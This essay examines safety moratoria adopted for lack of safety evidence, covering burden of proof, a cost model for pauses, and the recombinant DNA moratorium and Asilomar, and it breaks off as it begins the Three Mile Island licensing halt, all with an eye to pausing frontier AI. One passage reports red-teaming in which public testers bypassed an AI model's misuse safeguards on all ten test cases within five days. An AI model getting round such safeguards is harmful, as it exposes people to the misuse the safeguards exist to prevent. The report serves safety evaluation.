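# Moratoria adopted because safety evidence was lacking, and what they suggest about pausing frontier AI

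## What a safety moratorium is

A safety moratorium temporarily stops a defined activity because nobody can yet show that it is safe enough. Biologists agreed on one in 1974 for certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Since then, US regulators have for a time stopped licensing nuclear reactors, European governments have stopped approving genetically modified crops, and aviation authorities have grounded whole types of aircraft. In 2026, developers of advanced AI paused some of their own work. Calls for a wider pause on AI have made these episodes newly relevant, because they are the closest thing to a record of how a moratorium begins, holds and ends.

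Parson and Herzog (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a "temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". They place it between consent and prohibition, because the activity may later resume, resume under new controls, or stop for good. Among their twelve historical cases, some moratoria mark a truce or a partial victory in a moral conflict, as with whaling, and others keep a negotiation from breaking down. A safety moratorium belongs to the group they call risk-management moratoria. Its supporters believe that an activity could do serious harm that nobody understands well, that existing controls are inadequate, and that continuing makes matters worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. They want everyone to stop together because one laboratory or firm that stops alone changes little.

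### Bans, delays and conditional approvals

A ban is permanent, while a moratorium holds until certain conditions are met, as Josh Horton explains in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for restricting solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). A moratorium whose conditions are so demanding or so vague that nobody could ever meet them is a ban in practice. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan calls this "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The difference can be hard to see from outside. In 2019, scientists called for a temporary halt to heritable genome editing (changes to human DNA that children would inherit), but with no firm expiry date, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Barbara Prainsack, commenting on the same call, observes that science policy tends to use moratoria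 when nobody objects to a technology in principle and people need time to learn when it would be safe. A fair test of whether a pause is sincere is whether its supporters would accept the activity if the evidence came out well.

A routine delay is a procedure taking its normal time. An application may wait in a queue, or a firm may postpone a launch to fix a fault, but a complete application still gets a decision. The difference between a delay and a moratorium is less clear when the procedure stops producing decisions. Cook-Deegan describes how this happened to US research on in vitro fertilisation. Federal rules allowed funding only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the work, and around 1980 the board lost its budget and closed. Nobody declared a moratorium, but no project could get the review it needed for federal funding. A halt like this, caused by authorities not deciding,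 is a de facto moratorium.

Conditional approval differs from a moratorium in its starting point. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, compares two expert statements on heritable genome editing. In 2015 an international summit treated it as irresponsible "unless and until" certain conditions were met, and in 2017 a US National Academies report treated it as permissible "provided that" certain conditions were met. Even with identical conditions, the two policies would differ, because only the moratorium forbids the activity while nobody knows whether the conditions hold.

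### The burden of proof

That default decides who has to prove what. Many activities, such as running a laboratory experiment or training an AI model, are allowed unless a rule forbids them, so anyone who wants to stop them has to show that they are dangerous. Where the law requires approval in advance, as it does for reactors, airliners and genetically modified crops, the applicant first has to show that they are safe.

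A moratorium on an activity that needed no permission shifts the burden of proving safety to the people who want to continue it. The operator of a licensed activity already had that burden, and a moratorium means that the regulator no longer accepts the operator's earlier evidence as sufficient.

People have long disagreed about whether the burden of proof should shift to an activity's proponents under the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a threatened harm before science has settled cause and effect. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a strong version, in which the proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts favor a weaker reading, in which the principle does not by itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. On that reading,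 someone who wants a moratorium must still argue for it, and "nobody has proved this safe" is not enough, since nobody can prove the absence of all risk.

The rule for ending a pause also determines who has to make the case. If a pause expires on a set date unless renewed, those who want it to continue must win the argument again, whereas if it lasts until an authority lifts it, those who want to resume the activity must persuade that authority. The people who bear this burden sometimes help set the test they must meet. Parson and Herzog note that researchers may support a moratorium on their own field out of real concern, or because a voluntary stop calms outsiders and keeps control in the researchers' hands.

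### Three ways to lack safety evidence

Safety evidence means the tests, analyses and operating records used to show that a risk is acceptable. In several industries the operator assembles them into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some researchers now want safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: objectives the system must meet to count as safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do great harm. For a much more dangerous model, the developer must argue instead that safeguards work or that the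 model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

Seen this way, "safety evidence was lacking" covers three distinct situations.

**The hazard is unknown.** Nobody knows whether the activity is dangerous, or in what way, so nobody can confidently set the objectives of a safety case. The early recombinant DNA experiments are the standard example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, favours setting conservative limits early because the field has no reliable method for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Research into the hazard would help, but the experiments that would settle the question may be the ones people fear, which makes a pause awkward.

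**The hazard is known but the safeguard is unproven.** Everyone agrees that a more transmissible virus could start an outbreak, for instance, but people dispute whether laboratories can contain it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an AI example, a test of a model's defences against misuse. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make the protected model produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods that worked on all ten within five days. The safeguard had looked good mostly because too few people had attacked it. In cases like these, the direct remedy is harder testing, which can continue while the activity itself is paused.

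**An accepted safety argument turns out to be wrong.** A regulator approves an aircraft or a reactor, and after some time in operation an accident contradicts the analysis behind the approval. The regulator then lacks an explanation of what failed and a repair that fits it. The accident also tends to raise doubts about similar machines, because the same officials approved them using the same methods. This helps explain why a regulator may stop a whole class of equipment after a single failure.

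### Four questions for every pause

A pause can look decisive in a headline and amount to little in practice. Four questions bring out the difference.

A pause can be anticipatory, adopted because of a forecast hazard before any harm has occurred, or incident-triggered, adopted after an accident or near miss has undermined confidence. This difference affects how much agreement there is at the start and what kind of evidence people look for.

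Parson and Herzog set two requirements for the scope of a risk-management moratorium. The moratorium must cover the activities that cause concern, and it must not obstruct the research and rule-making that would let people assess and control them. If the scope is too broad, it stops the work that could end the pause.

A moratorium's lever is the power that enforces it: a licence, funding, market approval, peer pressure, or control of an input that the activity needs. A group that pauses its own work can usually enforce the pause only by persuasion, while an outside authority can use money or law. Each lever also has a limited reach. The US block on in vitro fertilisation research worked through federal funding, so private clinics continued without it, and the government, with no grants to attach conditions to, lost the means to steer or even monitor the work.

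*What was the exit condition?* The exit condition is what must be true, or who must agree, for the pause to end. Parson and Herzog distinguish a date, an observable fact about the world and a decision rule such as a majority vote. Finke, writing about agreements to limit AI, asks whether a condition tracks the real risk, whether everyone can verify it, whether it leaves states enough sovereignty, and whether it has a precedent. The first two criteria conflict. Finke grades a fixed time limit as easy to verify but poor at tracking risk, and "enough progress in safety" as good at tracking risk but open to dispute over whether anyone has reached it. Finke also reviewed a set of treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly address members that want to leave early.

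Some pauses end without anyone learning much about the hazard. In a procedural settlement, for example, new rules, reviews or oversight make people willing to resume.

### When a pause pays

A small model shows what a pause has to achieve to be worth its cost. Suppose that an activity is dangerous with probability p, and that going ahead with it, if it is dangerous, causes harm H. Proceeding at once then has an expected cost of pH. A pause of T months costs c a month, and with probability q it reveals or removes the danger in time to avert the harm. Otherwise the activity resumes with the danger still in it. The expected cost of pausing is therefore cT + p(1 − q)H, and this is less than pH exactly when

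cT < pqH.

If p = 0.05, H = 1,000 (in the same unit as the costs), q = 0.6 and c = 2 a month, proceeding has an expected cost of 50. A six-month pause would cost 12 and leave an expected harm of 20, for a total of 32. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30, so at 2 a month the two options break even at 15 months.

Fifteen months is an upper limit, so if six months would achieve the same q, six is better. More realistically, q grows as the pause goes on, and another month is then worth having only if it raises q by more than c/(pH), which is 0.04 here, or four percentage points. The limit is proportional to p, q and H, so halving any one of them reduces it to seven and a half months. Multiplying H by a thousand, as someone who fears human extinction might, raises it to 15,000 months. At that point the formula no longer helps in choosing a length, and the argument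 shifts to q and to what the model leaves out.

A moratorium on AI development does not make the world safe while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI model from the danger of having the current one in use. A pause removes only the first danger, and the second keeps accumulating every month.

Treating c as a constant is another problem, since a month's delay may do far more harm in some cases than in others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than humans to performing risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that such an AI might prevent many future deaths. Someone who doubts that benefit, or who counts future generations as well as people now alive, will assign different values to c and H.

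The model also leaves out rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation of an AI race, a leader that pauses alone can do so for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Such a leader could not use all 15 months of the worked example. The 12-month figure is closer to an assumption than a finding, though, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the simulation's fixed targets. Critics of an AI moratorium go further and argue that each state has a reason to defect whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines that claim using game theory and finds conditions under which a moratorium is in a state's own interest, but concedes that the room for one currently looks limited.

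A pause can also make the eventual danger worse. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on computer systems that might have experiences of their own, lists several ways this could happen. Unused progress may build up and be released all at once when the restrictions lift. Work may move underground, where standards are lower. Society may lose the chance to learn from small, low-stakes steps. In the model, each of these would raise p or H after the pause, and a large enough rise would cancel the gain from q.

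Nobody knows q, the productivity of safety research, in advance. Gan considers a scenario where a regulator caps the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and promises that development will finish no more than 12 months late. Meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months of safety research with all of a laboratory's computing power, out of the 30 months available. If safety research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgments, so the exact percentage is not reliable. But with any inputs, the regulator would have to commit before anyone had measured how productive safety research is.

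In the extreme case where q is zero, the condition becomes cT < 0, which no pause can satisfy, because the danger is the same at the end as at the start and the delay has done some harm. The design of a pause can be enough to make q zero. The rules Gan compares include two pauses on building stronger models. The first moves all computing power to serving customers, so safety research stops too. The second moves the freed computing power into safety research, and it is the only one of the two that builds any protection during the pause.

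Bostrom's timing model leads to a similar conclusion, with one exception that the simple inequality misses because it assumes the activity eventually resumes. Very slow safety progress generally favours launching sooner, since waiting reduces the risk so little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and progress is negligible, the best choice in his model is never to launch. When q is zero, then, the choice is between proceeding and banning the activity, and a pause is a poor substitute for either. *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2018) makes a similar criticism of actual policy, arguing that policymakers have often overreacted to new reproductive science with a ban or a pause, and so gave up the dialogue and time-limited oversight that might have taught them something.

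## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1974–1976

The biologists who paused part of their own work in 1974 did not know whether it was dangerous. They worked with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Bacteria use the same chemical code as people, so a bacterium can copy a piece of foreign DNA along with its own. A biologist cuts out the foreign DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. The biologist then inserts the fragment into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome and sometimes pass to one another. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies it, including the foreign fragment, each time it divides, so an overnight culture yields billions of copies.

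The usual host was *Escherichia coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a species that lives in the human gut. Most biologists thought K-12 had become too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven hazards scientists were discussing by 1973. One was that K-12 might pass a harmful plasmid to a hardier relative before it died.

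### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The first alarm concerned a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and many people had already received it in contaminated early lots of polio vaccine. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz was to join SV40 genes to a bacterial plasmid and grow the result in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour genes into an organism that lives in people. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Pollack also helped draft a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about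 such experiments but never sent it.

Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that he did so because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. Biologists in Europe were also discussing these risks. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented his work and about eighty people then argued about the hazards until midnight.

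Laboratory habits made the worry more reasonable. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls biologists handling viruses on open benches and transferring cultures by mouth with cotton-plugged pipettes. Many newcomers had trained as chemists and knew little about infection. Fredrickson took part in the events he describes, as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

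In January 1973 Berg and others gathered about 100 scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss viruses in the laboratory. According to Fredrickson, they could not find any known virus that the evidence tied to human cancer, and data on people who had received the contaminated vaccine suggested no change in cancer rates. They agreed that a fuller study was needed.

Soon afterwards, joining DNA became much easier. Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, had found that the restriction enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, worked with Stanley Cohen at Stanford, who studied plasmids. In 1973 they spliced together two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, put the hybrid into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria copied it. With John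 Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. Berg's original plan had needed a specialised laboratory and laborious chemistry, whereas many laboratories could use the Cohen–Boyer method on almost any DNA.

### The Berg letter

Boyer described the first result in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small private meetings where scientists share unpublished work. Somebody in the audience remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after many people had left, the rest talked for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. Singer and Söll then sent a draft letter to all the attendees. Peterson reports strong support for sending it to the Academy but only a slim majority for publishing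 it. *Science* printed it that September.

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Some of them thought a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own experiments, and there was little precedent for one. The closest parallel Peterson finds is a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Nobody at the meeting specialised in plasmids. According to an account Fredrickson cites, Cohen heard about this the next day and threatened to write his own letter, and Berg responded by asking him to sign theirs. Boyer, Davis and David Hogness also signed, so the eleven signatories included the people who had just invented the method.

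In the letter, which *Science* and *Nature* published in July 1974, the signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new self-copying plasmids that could give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, that it did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

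For a much larger set of experiments, those joining animal DNA to a plasmid or to a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They urged caution because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Berg's SV40 plan fell within the deferral, while the frog experiment, which had excited other biologists most, would have needed only careful thought. Peterson explains that the group readily agreed on which experiments to defer but disagreed about animal DNA, because that category covered so many experiments with such different risks.

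The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better, "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The second condition allowed the pause to end without anyone learning whether the experiments were dangerous. The signatories also asked NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the pause an approximate end date.

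### Did everybody comply?

Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed the moratorium, though many resented it. The National Library of Medicine repeats the claim. Fredrickson, who interviewed eleven participants for his history, records no breach. There is also positive evidence of compliance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he was already doing. A company that sold restriction enzymes stated, in a notice enclosed with a shipment to Singer's laboratory, that it supplied the enzymes on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments.

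Still, nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" can only mean that no violation came to light. There is some reason to doubt full compliance, because in 1972 NIH began requiring outside scientists to sign an agreement before they could receive certain hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to keep it. The moratorium was also not entirely voluntary. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the deferred experiments, at a time when the British public was nervous about laboratories after smallpox escaped from one in London in 1973 and killed two people. In France, the state research agency imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants in the summer of 1974.

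Several things probably helped the pause hold. It covered only two types of experiment, left most of the field open, and was likely to last less than a year. Few laboratories could do the work, they depended on public grants, and their scientists mostly knew one another. A laboratory also had little to gain by breaking the pause in secret, because biologists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach.

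That last incentive weakened once companies had a stake. Yi reports that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the later safety rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that local rules would delay him at home. Neither case is direct evidence about compliance in 1974, but both suggest that compliance depended on conditions that were about to disappear.

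### Four days at Asilomar

The promised conference met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg drew up the final list from suggestions by the other organisers. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

Hardly any of the participants had worked on epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had, asked the members of one panel whether they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. He later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, regretted the absence of ecologists. The organisers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of Science for the People, a left-wing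 group of scientists. He could not come, and the organisers declined to invite the junior colleague he suggested. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson notes that the conference did not formally discuss the letter.

The organisers also kept off the agenda whether the research should happen at all, how armies might use it in biological weapons, and the ethics of altering human genes. They asked speakers to say little about benefits. There was already commercial interest in the work. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi reports that Berg knew about it.

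Three working groups had prepared proposals. The plasmid group divided experiments into six classes, from those with known and insignificant hazards to those too dangerous to do yet under any circumstances. The group on animal viruses wrote two pages, one of them a dissent by Andrew Lewis of NIH, who wanted virus experiments to wait for safer carriers. The group on DNA from higher organisms ranked dangers for which, as Fredrickson notes, it had almost no data.

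On the second day James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Scientists had learned little more about the hazards in that time. The only new biological evidence Fredrickson mentions came from Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, who presented experiments suggesting K-12 was unlikely to transfer plasmids to other gut bacteria.

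Two other ideas moved the conference towards agreement. The first was grading experiments by risk, which let people argue about particular precautions instead of whether to allow all the experiments or none. Berg later said that this turned the debate around. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, had already recommended graded categories to a British working party, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*. At Asilomar he also pressed for the second idea, biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids that cannot survive if they escape.

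The other was the lawyers' session on the third evening. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public, through government, would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin explained how a court might hold them liable for an accident, and added that the US Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories as workplaces. Fredrickson writes that the talks made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organising committee spent that night drafting a statement.

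On the last morning Brenner proposed that participants vote on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. They overwhelmingly agreed. Just before lunch Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson, who had been critical, voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues and did not want to be completely negative. The vote was lopsided but hurried, and some of those in favour were agreeing to an outline.

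### Matching containment to a guessed risk

The organisers published the summary statement in *Science* in June 1975. It contained a scheme with four levels of containment, each of which added precautions to the level below it, and it told scientists to match the level to the estimated risk. As Peterson sets it out:

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary good practice in a clinical microbiology laboratory: lab coats, no eating, plugged or mechanical pipettes, prompt disinfection |
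| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Mechanical pipettes only, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Joining uncharacterised DNA from warm-blooded animals, or harmless segments of tumour-virus DNA, to a bacterial plasmid | Gloves, negative air pressure, filters on vacuum lines, and hosts and plasmids weakened so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
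| High | Some work with highly dangerous organisms | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and rigorously tested hosts and plasmids |

Suppose a biologist wanted to cut up all the DNA of a mouse, splice the fragments at random into plasmids, and grow them in *E. coli*, which biologists called a shotgun experiment. This would require moderate containment, meaning a room under negative pressure, gloves, safety cabinets, and a weakened strain of bacteria. Minimal containment would not be enough because mice and bacteria do not ordinarily exchange genes. On that basis alone the experiment might qualify for low containment, as frog DNA would. But nobody knows what the individual fragments do, and the working group on higher organisms had reasoned that mammalian DNA is riskier to people because viruses move more easily between closely related species.

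The last requirement was the hard one to meet in February 1975, because the safer carrier that some phage specialists had sketched overnight during the conference existed only on paper. At a workshop on the subject that December, suitable hosts were still described as available soon. A biologist planning a mouse experiment could therefore have read that the pause was over and still have been unable to begin.

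The conference statement recommended that scientists hold back from some experiments even in the best facilities then available, so part of the original moratorium in effect continued. These experiments were certain work with known carcinogens, toxin genes and genes for antibiotic resistance, and the growth of potentially harmful hybrids in volumes of ten litres or more.

The participants knew that the risk levels were educated guesses. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they expected to match containment to risk by intuition at first and to improve the match as knowledge grew. The guesses leaned towards caution, and the scheme allowed them to be corrected. Participants also called for experiments solely to test whether the organisms could escape and spread.

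### The NIH guidelines

The day after the conference, an NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. Many biologists thought a draft from the summer of 1975 was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar, and 48 signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, convened a public meeting in February 1976 with an advisory panel that included ethicists, a judge and two college students. He issued the guidelines in June 1976.

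The guidelines had two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, the airlocks and showers that scientists use for the most dangerous known pathogens. P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory. Biological containment ran from EK1, ordinary E. coli K-12, to EK3. EK2 required a strain genetically altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required scientists to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

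A rough calculation shows why the guidelines combined the two scales. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so a one-millilitre spill of an EK2 strain would leave about ten survivors. If physical precautions kept all but one spill in a thousand inside the laboratory, an average of 0.01 survivors per spill would get out. The figures can be multiplied in this way only if the two barriers fail independently. One careless worker could defeat both by picking up the wrong strain and then pouring it down a sink.

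NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. The department's lawyers had warned Fredrickson that NIH had no authority to make binding rules, but the agency paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support. It could not enforce the guidelines on companies that took no federal grants. Congress considered several bills to regulate the work but passed none.

Accounts differ on when the pause ended. One date is February 1975, seven months after the Berg letter, when the scientists at Asilomar voted to let work resume. Peterson writes that experiments resumed only after the guidelines appeared in mid-1976, and that scientists were still observing the moratorium in the months between. Both accounts may be partly right, because the interim rules allowed work from February 1975, but anyone whose experiment needed a weakened host or a special laboratory had to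 wait for one.

### Cambridge declares its own moratorium

The month NIH issued its guidelines, Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened the question. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there. According to Scheffler, Harvard biologists who opposed the plan brought in a city councillor, and a newspaper article then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university. At public hearings, Vellucci asked why such experiments belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the work was safe, he brought up the millions of dead fish he had seen in the Charles River as a boy.

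That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium that, by Scheffler's account, covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. Its authority differed from NIH's because a Massachusetts city could prohibit anything it judged harmful to public health, whoever paid for it. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board required scientists to prove safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

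Despite that standard, in January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research. The resulting ordinance adopted the NIH guidelines, added safeguards such as health monitoring, and prohibited P4 work. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained that the city now forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. The second moratorium therefore disrupted some research, but it ended much as the first had, with rules and oversight, this time written by non-scientists.

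### When the evidence arrived

Scientists learned most of what they know about the hazard after the work had resumed:

| Date | Status of the work | Evidence about the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1973 | No restrictions | No known virus shown to cause human cancer |
| July 1974 | Two types of experiment deferred | No direct tests of recombinant organisms |
| February 1975 | Work resumes under interim rules | Early evidence that K-12 rarely passes on plasmids in the gut |
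| June 1976 | NIH guidelines in force | Still no direct test of the main fears |
| 1977–1978 | Work continues under the guidelines | Workshops conclude that the worst fears will not materialise |
| End of 1978 | First substantial relaxation | As above, plus several years of work without an accident |
| March 1979 | Relaxed guidelines in force | Publication of the polyoma tests |

Specialists at the 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, judged that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by accident. Much of the reasoning was already available at Asilomar. Fredrickson says the plasmid group's report contained similar calculations, but the conference moved too fast for participants to reflect on them. A longer meeting, or one with more specialists in infectious disease, might have reached the same conclusion two years earlier.

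Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the most direct test. Their team joined DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very readily, to plasmids in K-12. They then fed the bacteria to mice and injected mice with them, and the mice did not become infected. The team published the results in *Science* in March 1979. The test involved one virus and a feeble host, so it could not show that every combination was safe, but it did address the original worry about viral genes in gut bacteria. It was also a type of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to defer, so keeping the deferral in place until the work was proved safe would have ruled out one of the best ways to test its safety.

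In terms of the simple model of a pause, the seven months of 1974–1975 produced little direct knowledge. Their value was in precautions, since the moratorium gave scientists time to agree on containment and start designing weaker bacteria. The pause ended with an agreement on procedures, and evidence later led to looser rules. That evidence has held up. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

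### Prudence or self-protection?

Critics complain that the scientists defined the problem so that only scientists could solve it, though they have never disputed that the signatories took a hazard seriously before anyone was hurt. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge review board, objected to the choice of participants at Asilomar, the unclear way they reached decisions, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the handling of dissent. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky thought the organisers could have sought nominations from public health bodies and invited environmental and occupational health groups, though he admitted that they would have risked losing control of the issues. The historian Susan Wright called Congress's later failure to regulate private use of recombinant DNA a "non-decision".

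Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* also disputed the pace, arguing that the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20, so society had time for five or ten years of slow research into the hazards. This assumes that each month of delay does almost no harm, which is hard to defend to anyone who would need a resulting medicine in the meantime.

Berg answers that the conference had only a few days to address an urgent question, whether the planned experiments could make people ill, while gene therapy and modified crops were still far off. He also argues that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves, in front of reporters who were free to criticise them afterwards. He concedes, though, that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and "not in leaving the rules" to others. Peterson likewise reports that some participants feared a government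 ban unless they showed that they took the hazards seriously. The record therefore supports the charge of self-protection, but it does not show that self-protection made the safety decisions worse. Some of the specialists missing from Asilomar, such as Anderson, thought its fears were exaggerated, so a broader guest list might have produced looser rules.

By the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, people had proposed Asilomar as a model for other fields, which gave historians marking the occasion more reason to look at who was invited. Influenza researchers paused their own bird flu experiments in 2012, and some people now want an Asilomar for AI. Yi argues that accounts of the conference have paid too little attention to money. Stanford claimed that its patent would help control the technology for safety, but Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively controlled it for that purpose in the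 commercial race that followed.

Scheffler challenges the assumption, shared by the scientists and many of their critics, that outside regulation would hold the research back. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for a US site in 1980, its managers knew Cambridge had stricter rules than other places. They chose it partly because it was close to MIT and Harvard, and partly because Cambridge had already settled its argument, while neighbouring towns might still object. Biogen's inquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA ordinance in 1978. The company worked with officials to write a new one, which the council passed in 1981, with Vellucci voting against.

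## The reactor licensing halt after Three Mile Island, 1979–1980

Unlike the biologists who paused in 1974, who had needed nobody's permission for their experiments, an American electricity company that wanted a nuclear reactor needed federal permission twice. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the two steps to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The company first submitted a safety analysis of the proposed plant and applied for a construction permit. When it had finished building, it applied for an operating licence, which let it load fuel and start the reactor. From 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency run by five commissioners, made both decisions.

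A company could get a construction permit without a final design if it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public. Officials knew that this let construction begin before every safety question was settled, but they accepted it because the technology was young and the government wanted it to grow quickly. The system also made refusing an operating licence far more expensive than refusing a construction permit, because by then the company had a finished power station standing idle and interest to pay on the money it had borrowed to build it.

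The NRC could also order a running reactor to shut down. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, it ordered five shut down at the same time.

### Five reactors and a mistake in addition

On 13 March 1979 the NRC gave the owners of Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia 48 hours to shut their reactors down. No accident had occurred; the NRC acted because of an error in a computer program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used to check whether the plants' safety pipes would survive an earthquake.

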